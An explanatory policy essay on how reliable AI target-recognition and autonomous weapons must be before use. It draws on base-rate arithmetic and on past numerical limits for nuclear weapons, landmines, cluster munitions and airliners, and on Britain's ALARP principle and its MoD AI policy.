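# How reliable AI must be before it is used to kill, and who decides

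## What counts as a failure, and how a failure rate is stated

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to choose targets in two main ways. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision aid finds, ranks or recommends targets, while a person makes the formal decision to strike. Many of both contain learned systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Learned systems are sometimes wrong, as soldiers and earlier weapons have always been. Someone therefore has to decide how often a machine may be wrong when the result is a death, and whether anyone can show that it meets that standard.

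Suppose a company offers a defence ministry a target-recognition system that it describes as "95% accurate". The software examines drone images and flags anything it classifies as an enemy vehicle. An official must decide whether to approve the system. The official cannot tell from the 95% alone which mistakes make up the other 5%, or in what conditions the company measured them. The official also cannot tell what share of the flags will be correct, which is what many people would take the 95% to mean.

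### Kinds of failure

A false positive occurs when the system flags something that is not a target. If a weapon or a person acts on the flag, this can cause an unintended engagement, which is force used against people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. A false negative occurs when the system misses a real target, which leaves the threat in place.

A malfunction is a breakdown of the machine itself, regardless of what its sensors detect. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computers shut down when crossing the international date line triggered a software fault that testers had not caught.

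Loss of control is the failure in which operators can no longer stop or correct the system in time. Scharre uses the phrase more broadly, for any case where an autonomous system departs from its operator's intentions, but his analysis shows why the narrower sense deserves its own name. He splits risk into the probability of a failure and the damage the system could do before somebody steps in. One wrong shot and a weapon that keeps firing at the wrong things until its magazine is empty can start from the same misclassification. What separates them is the time to corrective action. The Pentagon's rules address this directly: a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must break it off or ask an operator for further input, under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems. (The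 White House ordered an update in June 2026, which was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared.)

The same Department of Defense directive defines failure broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended function. The listed causes include human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". If an enemy successfully jams or deceives the weapon, that therefore counts as a failure of the weapon. This makes sense for a commander, who cares about the outcome and not about whose fault it was, but it means the failure rate depends partly on the opponent and can change when the opponent learns something.

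An engagement can also be unintended without a false positive. Scharre describes an armed drone on patrol in a crisis that correctly identifies an enemy radar and destroys it, when no one wanted to start shooting. It is harder to classify a strike that an analyst orders after believing a mistaken flag. Read literally, the Pentagon's definition perhaps excludes this error, because the commander intended to strike that target. The better reading is that the engagement was unintended, because the commander meant to hit a fighter and hit somebody else.

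Sorting a real death into one of these categories can be difficult. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports on Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died in US airstrikes in Iraq in February 2024. The newspaper and the monitoring group Airwars identify him as the first civilian killed in a series of strikes acknowledged as AI-assisted. AI helped to find the targets, but this does not establish that AI made a mistake. Anyone compiling a failure rate has to know whether a civilian died because software flagged the wrong building, because a person chose the wrong one, or because the blast from a strike on the right building reached further than planned.

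### Accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety

Officials often use these four words as if they meant the same thing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on AI in national security, defines reliability as a system's ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Whether a system is reliable therefore depends on what is required of it. If the ministry requires 95% accuracy on clear-weather images, a system that gets one in twenty of those images wrong is reliable by this definition.

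*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses nearly the same definition, taken from an international standard, but includes the words "for a given time interval". The White House version has no interval, so a promise of reliability under it could cover one flight or twenty years. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that a reliability assessment estimates failure-free operation over a period in a specific context, and does not determine whether an output is correct, safe or robust. For example, a landmine can be extremely reliable at exploding when something heavy enough presses on it, whether that is a soldier or a farmer.

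Accuracy is the closeness of results to the truth. NIST recommends that testers consider false positive and false negative rates when measuring accuracy, and that they always pair these measurements with test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. The White House defines robustness as the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances the system wasn't intended for. NIST's wording, "its level of performance", is stricter, because "a level" could be a much lower one.

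Two reported cases show the difference between accuracy and robustness. Military Times recounts remarks by then Major General Daniel Simpson that an experimental US Air Force targeting system in 2021 was about 25% accurate in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, cites reported 2024 figures for Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, which correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. These numbers are old for this technology, and current systems may do far better. A tester who ran half the Maven trials in snow and half in good weather would have reported 45%, which is not the accuracy in either condition. An accuracy figure therefore needs to be reported with the system's operational profile, which is the mix of situations it meets in use and how often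 it meets each.

Safety is the hardest term to apply to weapons. NIST says a safe system should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. No weapon could meet that definition, because weapons are meant to endanger life. For weapons, safety has to be defined more narrowly, as keeping danger away from the weapon's own users and from people and things that nobody meant to attack. NSPM-11 does not define safety or accuracy, but it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which corresponds to the loss-of-control failure above.

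None of these definitions includes a number. The British Ministry of Defence's version, quoted in *The UK's AI Principles*, requires systems to perform as expected "within acceptable performance parameters", which leaves someone else to decide what is acceptable.

### Failures per what?

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, so the same weapon can look excellent or alarming depending on what counts as an opportunity.

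A low failure rate per engagement can still mean many wrong strikes. During the 2026 Iran war, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, 1,000 of them on the first day, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. If 99% of those targets had been correct (an invented rate, used only for the arithmetic), there would have been ten wrong strikes on the first day and about 130 by 9 April.

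A rate per hour suits a weapon that searches for its own targets. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar emissions. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has already located. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same seeker, and it locked on to a wrong object once per 1,000 hours of searching, the chance of a wrong lock would be about 1 in 13,000 for each HARM and 1 in 400 for each Harpy. The Harpy would be about 33 times as likely to go wrong with identical software, and the actual gap would be larger because it also searches more ground.

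Even a small failure rate adds up over a weapon's service life. If the chance of failure in one engagement is *p*, and engagements are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* engagements is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 engagements is 63%. The assumption of independence is probably too generous. Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, whereas identical weapons share their flaws. A fleet with a low average failure rate might have no failures for years and then a great many in one afternoon, and its average could be the same as that of a fleet whose failures happen one at a time.

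A usable requirement names what to measure, the acceptable value and the conditions. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), Hall, who worked on autonomy for the US Joint Staff, sketched one for the delay in passing on target data: a "threshold" of 5 seconds in a permissive environment and an "objective" of 2 seconds in a nonpermissive one. Hall described a threshold as the limit of acceptable performance that available technology could achieve at low to medium risk. This ties the number to what engineers can build rather than to how much harm a failure would do, so a threshold could be achievable and still too lax.

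### Why most of the flags can be wrong

The denominator that misleads people most is the one behind "95% accurate", which counts every object the software examines, not just those it flags as targets. Suppose the drone's software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets, and correctly classifies 95% of the targets and 95% of the non-targets. It flags 95 of the 100 targets, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 non-targets, which is 495 objects. The operators therefore receive 590 flags, of which only 95, or about 16%, are correct.

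Nobody has lied about the 95%. The software classified 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly. It is wrong about 5% of the non-targets it examines and wrong in 84% of the flags it raises, and both are true error rates for the same software on the same day. (A program that never flagged anything would be right about 9,900 objects, and its maker could advertise it as 99% accurate.)

The cause is the base rate, the share of all the objects examined that really are targets. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of targets that the system flags and *f* the share of non-targets that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With *s* at 95% and *f* at 5%, the result depends heavily on *b*:

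| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |

The top row matches a company's test on images, half of which show tanks. An army searching a city is probably much nearer the bottom. The software now flags 1 in 20 non-targets. If 1 object in 100 is a target, it could flag only 5 of the 9,900 non-targets, or about 1 in 2,000, for 95% of its flags to be correct while it still finds 95 of the 100 targets.

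With a decision aid, people review the flags before any strike, while an autonomous weapon acts without that review. How many of the 495 false flags reviewers would catch is a separate question, because operators often miss the machine's errors.

### Who bears each error

Operators can reduce false positives, but they will then miss more targets. Software of this kind typically gives each object a score and flags those above a cut-off, which the operators can move. Suppose there are 100 targets and 9,900 non-targets, and a stricter cut-off reduces false flags from 5% of non-targets to 1% but also reduces the share of targets found from 95% to 80%. The operators then get 80 correct flags and 99 false ones, so about 45% of flags are correct, and they miss 20 targets instead of 5. A looser cut-off might find 99 targets but produce 1,980 false flags. These figures are illustrative, but with the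 same software and the same images, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. Better sensors, better training data or a second independent source can reduce both at once.

The Pentagon defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This does not mean never engaging targets, which would eliminate false positives but miss every real target.

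The two errors tend to harm different people, but the groups overlap. A missed target usually endangers the troops of the side using the system and their allies, but a missed rocket launcher may also kill civilians in the town it fires on. A false positive may kill civilians near the fighting or friendly soldiers. The risk to friendly soldiers worries the American military's own supporters. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in June about the risks to servicemembers, allies and partners. The questions his office published included how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire by autonomous or AI-enabled systems and what would protect civilians in countries that host US forces.

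The software may correctly recognise a soldier in enemy uniform and still be wrong to treat the soldier as a target, because the law of war forbids attacking someone who has surrendered. A soldier can lose the legal status of a target within seconds by raising both hands. If the people who labelled the test images wrote "soldier" rather than "lawful target", the test would count an attack on a surrendered soldier as a success.

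The right cut-off depends on how bad each error is. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed target, it makes sense to fire only when the chance that the object is a real target exceeds 10 in 11, or about 91%. By the same reasoning, an official who lets a weapon fire on all 590 flags accepts 495 wrongful strikes to hit 95 real targets, and so must believe that missing a target is at least 5.2 times as bad as hitting a non-target. That belief may be reasonable for a ship's gun facing incoming missiles over open sea, but it would be very hard to defend for a drone over a city.

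The arithmetic can be used to work out the official's valuation, but not to determine the right one. For that, governments, engineers and lawyers have proposed four standards: a fixed numerical limit, risk reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, the reasonable care that the law of war requires, and performance at least as good as a person's.

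## Numerical limits already set for weapons and aircraft

A fixed numerical limit, or quantitative target, is the maximum allowed probability of a specified event per specified exposure, such as one accidental detonation per million plane crashes. Governments have set such limits for nuclear weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and airliners. None was written for machine-learning systems, but all are old enough that their histories show why officials chose the number, how anyone could check it, and what officials did when it became inconvenient.

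### Nuclear weapons

A typical US requirement of the 1960s limited the probability of a premature nuclear detonation from component failure to one in a million during storage, transport and handling. It did not specify whether that meant per weapon, per year, or for the whole stockpile. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how this omission worried Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that sent requirements to the Atomic Energy Commission. If the limit applied to each of about 10,000 weapons, it would have allowed about a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, which no politician could have defended. The engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, had meant one in a million for each accident involving a weapon.

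In March 1968 Walske issued two limits, now called the Walske criteria. In normal conditions, the probability of a premature detonation must not exceed 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed 1 in a million per accident. A looser limit of 1 in 10,000 applied between launch and the final arming signal. If each of 10,000 weapons carries a risk of 1 in a billion, the national risk is about 1 in 100,000, which Stevens calls "probably an acceptable level of risk".

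Walske derived the limit for each weapon from a total risk that the country could tolerate, but that total left out accidents. The United States has had 32 nuclear weapon accidents, according to Wolfgang's *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012). Even if each accident had involved only one weapon, and that weapon had met the accident limit, the accidents together would have added a risk of about 1 in 31,000, three times the risk from normal conditions.

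An earlier attempt to set a limit started from deaths instead of explosions. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman explains, without endorsing it, the attempt's basic assumption that accidental detonations could be expected to kill about as many Americans a year as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes did. It isn't obvious why a government should be allowed to cause that many additional deaths.

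Walske also wrote that, as he understood it, the new standards would not increase the time or cost of developing weapons. He had consulted Sandia's engineers before settling on the numbers, so he may have been fairly reporting what they told him. His statement also suggests that he set the limits at a level the engineers already expected to reach.

The one-point safety rule followed in April 1968. A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, which a bullet or a fire might set off at a single point. If that happens, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The nuclear design has to achieve this without a separate safety device.

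The wording mattered because, Stevens reports, a detonation at one particular point was found to have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield, well above the limit of one in a million. A detonation was unlikely to start at exactly that point. If the chance of that were also put at 1 in 1,000, multiplying the two would give one in a million, and the design would pass. The 1968 wording rules out this calculation because the limit must be met for a detonation at any one point, however unlikely a detonation there is. Stevens thought the multiplication showed a fundamental weakness of probabilistic risk assessment, which tends to ignore how the errors in each estimate combine.

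Nobody could confirm a probability of one in a million by testing the finished weapon. Wolfgang calls such probabilities "almost impossible to verify", because the tests would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than anyone would ever build for the weapons. Calculation was not much better. Stevens recalls contractors' analyses that claimed probabilities as low as 1 in 100 billion, which no data could have supported. His department tried a computer analysis of an imaginary electric stove, an unclassified stand-in for a weapon's circuits, and found far too many possible failure paths to examine.

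Sandia's engineers changed the design instead, putting the electrical parts needed for detonation inside a sealed region and blocking the way in with two devices called strong links. One responds only to a coded input from the operator, and the other only to motion that matches a real flight. A third device, the weak link, is needed for detonation and breaks in a fire before the strong links can fail. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), an expert panel's report, tests and analysis gave confidence that each strong link would fail less than once in 1,000 times. If the links are independent, the chance of both failing is less than one in a million. The engineers therefore had to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each link, which is feasible, and make a convincing case that nothing would defeat both at once.

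No US nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but that was also true before 1968, so it is weak evidence that the criteria worked. Compliance was slow. Sandia developed the new system in 1972 and it entered the stockpile in 1977, but in 1990, 22 years after Walske issued the criteria, the House Armed Services Committee's panel found the system in only 52% of weapons. The rest did not meet the criteria. By then, better computer simulations had also shown that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed.

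The criteria also left out plutonium dispersal, a harm that had actually occurred. Crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium without any nuclear explosion. In 1990 there was still no numerical limit on dispersal. Around 1970, Stevens had commissioned a group to look for one, and it concluded that the limit would have to be too strict for weapon designers to accept.

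### Landmines

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* is a treaty on mines and booby traps, in force since 1998. The United Nations lists 107 parties to it. The treaty sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still function as mines after 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 mines may therefore leave up to 1,000 that have not self-destructed after 30 days, but only 10 that still work after 120 days.

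To make up the difference, each mine must also contain a component that runs out, such as a battery, without which it cannot explode. If the self-destruct mechanism fails in 10% of mines, this backup must work in 99% of those. As with the strong links, two modest failure rates multiply to give a much lower one, provided that the two mechanisms do not fail from the same cause.

The treaty text does not explain why the negotiators chose 10% rather than 5% or 20%. They let governments postpone compliance for existing mines for up to nine years after the treaty took effect. Belarus cited this clause when it joined in 2004, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl.

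The treaty is weak on checking compliance. It requires governments to design and build their mines to meet the limits, to report each year on matters such as the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, and to consult one another about problems, but it does not provide for inspectors or prescribe a test. Testing the 1-in-1,000 limit takes thousands of mines and four months. The same annex also requires a mine to give a detector at least as strong a signal as 8 grams of iron, which is much easier to check because anyone who captures one mine can test it in an afternoon.

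Even so, the limits have lasted. In December 2025 the Department of War (2025), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, withdrew the Biden administration's landmine policy and removed the geographic restrictions on using mines. Its interim policy kept the treaty's rules on self-destruction and applied a 30-day limit to all activated mines, including those laid by hand. Treaty obligations are harder to drop than a previous administration's policy. It probably also helped that the United States had already committed not to use mines without self-destruction mechanisms, so keeping the rules required little change.

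### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, called submunitions. Some fail to explode, and these duds can kill people for decades. In 2001, Defense Secretary William Cohen set a goal for at least 99% of future submunitions to work. In June 2008, a later defense secretary, Robert Gates, ordered that after 2018 US forces use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. Nobody could waive this rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2023). Senator Patrick Leahy called the 2008 plan a step back from Cohen's, according to Fox News' *Pentagon to Change Cluster Bomb Policy Amid Pressure*.

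The 1% limit on duds is a round number, not an estimate of tolerable harm. In the first three weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US and British forces used cluster munitions containing about 1.8 to 2 million submunitions. Even if all had met the limit, they could have left 18,000 to 20,000 duds.

The actual number was probably much higher. The Congressional Research Service reports that some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2% to 5%, while mine clearance specialists have often reported 10% to 30%. At the specialists' rates, the same submunitions would have left between 180,000 and 600,000 duds. Jacobs and Houlahan, two members of Congress who wrote to the defence secretary about cluster munitions, give a range of 2% to 40%. Soft or muddy ground, trees, air temperature, the age of the submunition and how it was delivered all affect the failure rate. A manufacturer can avoid most of these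 problems by testing new munitions on a dry, open range. Clearance teams go where the duds are, so their figures may be somewhat too high. Whether a weapon meets a 1% limit therefore depends mainly on who counts the duds and where.

In November 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan withdrew the rule against using cluster munitions that leave more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, thirteen months before it was due to take effect. The new policy let commanders use these munitions in extreme situations and let the Pentagon keep its old stock until it had enough replacements, with no deadline. Shanahan cited new threats and years of underinvestment in replacements, which the Pentagon itself had failed to buy in sufficient numbers over the previous nine years.

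New purchases still had to meet the 1% limit or have "advanced features". TWZ's *Here’s What You Need to Know About the US Military’s New Cluster* explains that a weapon could now exceed the limit if its submunitions disarmed or destroyed themselves within 15 minutes. This change is defensible because a disarmed submunition is much less dangerous than a live one, but it also means that a weapon can pass without any improvement in its dud rate. Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, argued that the new policy mostly kept to the old one and avoided a "self-imposed capability gap". Boone is right that the 1% limit stayed in the policy, but Shanahan removed the consequence of exceeding it.

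The United States is buying cluster munitions again. The Pentagon signed a deal worth at least $210 million for artillery shells from an Israeli state-owned manufacturer, according to media reports cited in Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026).

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bans cluster munitions but exempts weapons based on five design features instead of a dud rate. The weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each one must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic means of deactivating itself. The treaty requires all five features, although the Congressional Research Service's summary reads as if one or two were enough. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions without firing any, and the results do not depend on ground conditions such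 as mud. The treaty has 124 member countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026), but the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

The third feature is about choosing targets. The negotiators reasonably treated a submunition that finds its own target as safer than one that explodes wherever it lands, but they set no limit on how often it may find the wrong target. A submunition designed to engage tanks would still qualify if it often mistook tractors for tanks.

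### Airliners

The best-known numerical limit is in civil aviation. US and European regulators require each possible catastrophic failure on a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. A failure is catastrophic if it would be expected to destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people aboard.

European regulators' guidance explains where the one-in-a-billion limit comes from. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them. New aircraft should do no worse, so all system failures together should cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. But nobody can check that total until every system has been analysed. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures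 and gave each an equal share of the total, which is one per billion flight hours. The guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary.

Manufacturers show compliance mostly by analysis, using the measured failure rates of components to show that combinations of failures leading to disaster are rare enough. Regulators also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. They do not apply the one-in-a-billion calculation to software errors, because they see no feasible way to estimate how many errors remain in a finished program. Instead, they require a more rigorous development process where the consequences of an error would be worse. Applying aviation's number to learned systems would therefore go further than aviation does with ordinary software.

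The numerical limit also depends on how the failure is classified. Boeing classified an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's automatic trim software as "major", two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would react correctly and in time. The limit for a major failure is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A stricter limit for catastrophic failures would have made no difference, because Boeing did not apply that limit to this software.

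### The case for numbers, and against

Numerical limits can be compared directly only if they cover the same length of time. The nuclear weapon limit is one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, while the aircraft limit is one in a billion per flight hour. If a weapon lasts 30 years, or about 263,000 hours, the nuclear limit is about 263,000 times stricter per hour.

Auditors can also check compliance with a numerical limit. Because the 1990 panel had a specific criterion, it could report that 48% of the stockpile fell short. That finding would have been much harder to reach under the Pentagon's general policy, which called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". However, the panel counted weapons with the right equipment and did not measure their probability of detonation. In practice, engineers used the number to decide what equipment to build, and auditors checked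 whether the weapons had it.

A numerical limit is difficult to change quietly. Shanahan had to sign a memo to change one, and Reuters reported it the same day. Officials can relax a standard such as "acceptable levels" without telling anyone, and perhaps without noticing that they have done so.

The most serious objection is that such limits can be falsely precise. Around 1970, Sandia tested how circuit boards behave in extreme heat. The plastic around the circuits charred and began to conduct electricity, so short circuits between them were to be expected. Stevens writes that Sandia had production of a new warhead halted after about five units while engineers fixed the problem. Until then, a probability calculated from the circuit diagram would have been wrong for a burning weapon, because the charred plastic would have changed the circuit. The House Armed Services Committee's panel wrote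 that there is "nothing magic" about one in a million, and that it matters most to be confident of having achieved it. The objection is much weaker against limits like 1% or 10%, which testers can measure directly.

Manufacturers and officials can also manipulate the definition, or choose one that suits them, as with the multiplied probabilities for one-point safety and the classification of Boeing's software. The remedy is to define the event and the exposure more tightly, as Walske did, and to have someone other than the builder do the classification. For nuclear weapons, the Department of Defense sets the numerical criteria and the Department of Energy implements them. This separates the two jobs, but the Department of Defense is also the customer.

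The submunition rule shows that a government can abandon a numerical limit it would rather not meet. No other kind of standard can bind such a government either, but with a number, outsiders can at least see what the government has given up.

### Whether AI target recognition could have such a number

These limits worked best for physical events that left evidence, such as duds, which stay on the ground until somebody finds them. Whether an engagement was unintended depends on whom the commander meant to hit and who was there, and investigators may never establish either. The software's part in a death can also be unclear, as it was in the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

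The hazards in the nuclear case, such as burning jet fuel, were also fairly stable. An enemy studies target-recognition software and looks for better ways to make it fail, so a failure rate measured in March may be wrong by June. Civil aviation is closer to the nuclear case, because bad weather is dangerous but does not adapt.

Most importantly, engineers could split a limit too strict to test directly into limits they could test. Doing the same for target recognition, by requiring two systems to agree before a weapon fires, works well only if the systems make different mistakes. If each wrongly accepts 1 non-target in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same non-target 1 time in a million. But two systems trained on similar images will probably make similar mistakes. If the second repeats just one in ten of the first one's errors, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000,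 which is 100 times worse. Using different sensors, such as a camera and a radar, should help, but a good decoy may fool both.

The nuclear engineers' other idea applies better to autonomous weapons. They could not predict everything a complicated circuit might do in a fire, so they surrounded it with a few simple parts whose behaviour they could predict. An autonomous weapon could have a timer that disarms it after 20 minutes, a fixed boundary outside which it cannot fire, and a separate circuit for calling off an attack. None of these needs a learned system, so testers could hold them to numerical limits much as they do a mine's self-destruct mechanism. This would limit the damage from an unreliable target recogniser, but the weapon could still attack a farmer inside the boundary during those 20 minutes.

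Target-recognition software could also have a numerical reliability limit if its task were narrow enough. When a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles over open sea, few kinds of object appear, and testers can reproduce most of them. For a drone over a city, any single figure would hide large differences in reliability between streets, seasons and opponents.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires commanders and developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but gives no figure. The numbers in Hall's sketch of a requirement were for the delay in passing on target data, not for hitting the wrong target. Some militaries have also set limits on the civilian deaths they expect from a strike, but these limits cover civilians killed when a strike hits its intended target.

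Officials who wanted a numerical limit could derive one as Walske did. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in about six weeks of the 2026 Iran war. If a government would tolerate ten wrong strikes in a campaign of that size, the limit would be 1 in 1,300 engagements. If it would tolerate only one, the limit would be 1 in 13,000, and testers would need far more trials to show that a system met it. It is harder for an official to choose how many wrong strikes to tolerate, and to sign a document stating that number, than to do the arithmetic.

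## Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

Britain's main safety standard requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Engineers call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". No official has to choose a tolerable number of deaths in advance, but someone still has to choose an awkward number when deciding what "grossly" means.

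### From a coal mine to three bands of risk

The rule comes from a lawsuit over a death in a mine. A Mr Edwards was walking along a roadway when part of it collapsed on him, according to *Reasonably Practicable*, a set of training slides from the Barbados Labour Department. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every such road. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable", according to CASCAIDr's 2017 summary of the case.

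In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh a risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. A safeguard is therefore compulsory even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk. The burden of proving that a safeguard was unreasonable falls on the mine owner, not the widow.

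On its own, this rule sets no upper limit on risk. An extremely dangerous activity meets it if nothing affordable would make the activity safer. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, added a limit after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 the inquiry's head, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the regulator publish tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power. By 1992 HSE had divided risks into three bands, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards.

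HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies the bands to hazards in general. A risk is normally intolerable, whatever the benefits, if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who are exposed to a risk for society's benefit. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for workers and the public alike, and the regulator would not usually require further action to reduce it. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

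HSE describes these figures as guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, the death rate among British construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. In practice, most of the pressure to improve safety therefore comes from the ALARP test rather than the limits.

The ceiling has a further weakness for weapons because it limits the risk to each person but not the number of deaths. Suppose a weapon's errors gave each of a city's million residents a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a year. The weapon would kill about 100 residents a year, and the risk to each would still be just within the limit for the public. HSE recognises this problem and has a separate criterion for disasters, under which an accident at a single industrial site that kills 50 or more people should not be expected more than once in 5,000 years. That criterion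 would not cover a weapon that killed 100 people in 100 separate strikes, and HSE warns that the criterion may not suit risks very different from those of industrial sites.

### How much is "grossly"?

Suppose a safeguard for a targeting system costs £4 million and would remove a 1 in 20 chance, over the system's life, of an error that kills ten people. On average, it would prevent half a death. If preventing one death is worth about £2 million, the benefit is £1 million, a quarter of the safeguard's cost.

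An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the safeguard. Under ALARP, the answer depends on the disproportion factor, which is the multiple of the benefit that the cost must exceed before the owner may refuse. The ministry can leave the safeguard out if the factor is three, but has to pay for it if the factor is five. Asquith gave no figure, so two honest officials could agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether its risk was ALARP.

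The answer also depends on the value assigned to a life. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, taken from the appraisal of new road schemes, and the £2 million used here is a rough adjustment for inflation. At £1 million, the same safeguard would cost eight times its benefit. HSE stresses that its figure is the value of reducing risk, not of a real person's life, and that higher values suit risks to which people are especially averse. The risk of being killed by a machine's mistake could well be one of these.

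A good reason to skew the balance towards safety is that the mine owner keeps the money saved on roof supports, while the miner bears the risk of the collapse. An even balance would let the owner risk somebody else's life for a small saving. A defence ministry that leaves a safeguard out of a weapon is in much the same position, and the people at risk may have even less influence over it than miners had over the Coal Board.

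### How British defence applies this to AI

Employers in Britain must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) to meet their duty of care, and the defence secretary's policy extends this requirement to all defence activities, according to the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases*.

The Ministry of Defence's directive on AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The current public version was issued in November 2024, and the ministry still called it the principal policy framework for AI in a 2025 report. It covers object-recognition software and decision aids as well as autonomous systems. It does not use the term ALARP. For safety, it refers project teams to the general defence rules and to a defence standard that defines "safe" as freedom from "unacceptable or intolerable levels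 of harm".

JSP 936 also requires teams to set performance targets for the conditions in which the AI will operate, and to show that it meets them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Teams must limit the system's behaviour so that the risks are easier to quantify, for example by restricting where it operates, for how long, or what it can do. The people who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the system's life. The ministry sets no common scale of dependability, so a team could meet all these requirements with a target that was too lax.

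British forces also have duty holders, people with assigned responsibility for the safety of an activity. JSP 936 mentions senior, delivery and operating duty holders, but it does not require any of them to certify personally that the risk to life from an AI system is ALARP and tolerable. The closest requirement applies to the responsible AI senior officer, whom each major defence organisation must appoint. When a system passes from one organisation to another, for example from developers to a fighting unit, the receiving organisation's officer must "understand and accept the risk" of using it. The ministry also says that responsibility does not rest solely with the operator or the duty holder. This is fair to an operator who had no part in choosing the training data, but sharing responsibility can make it harder to find anyone who will answer for a particular death.

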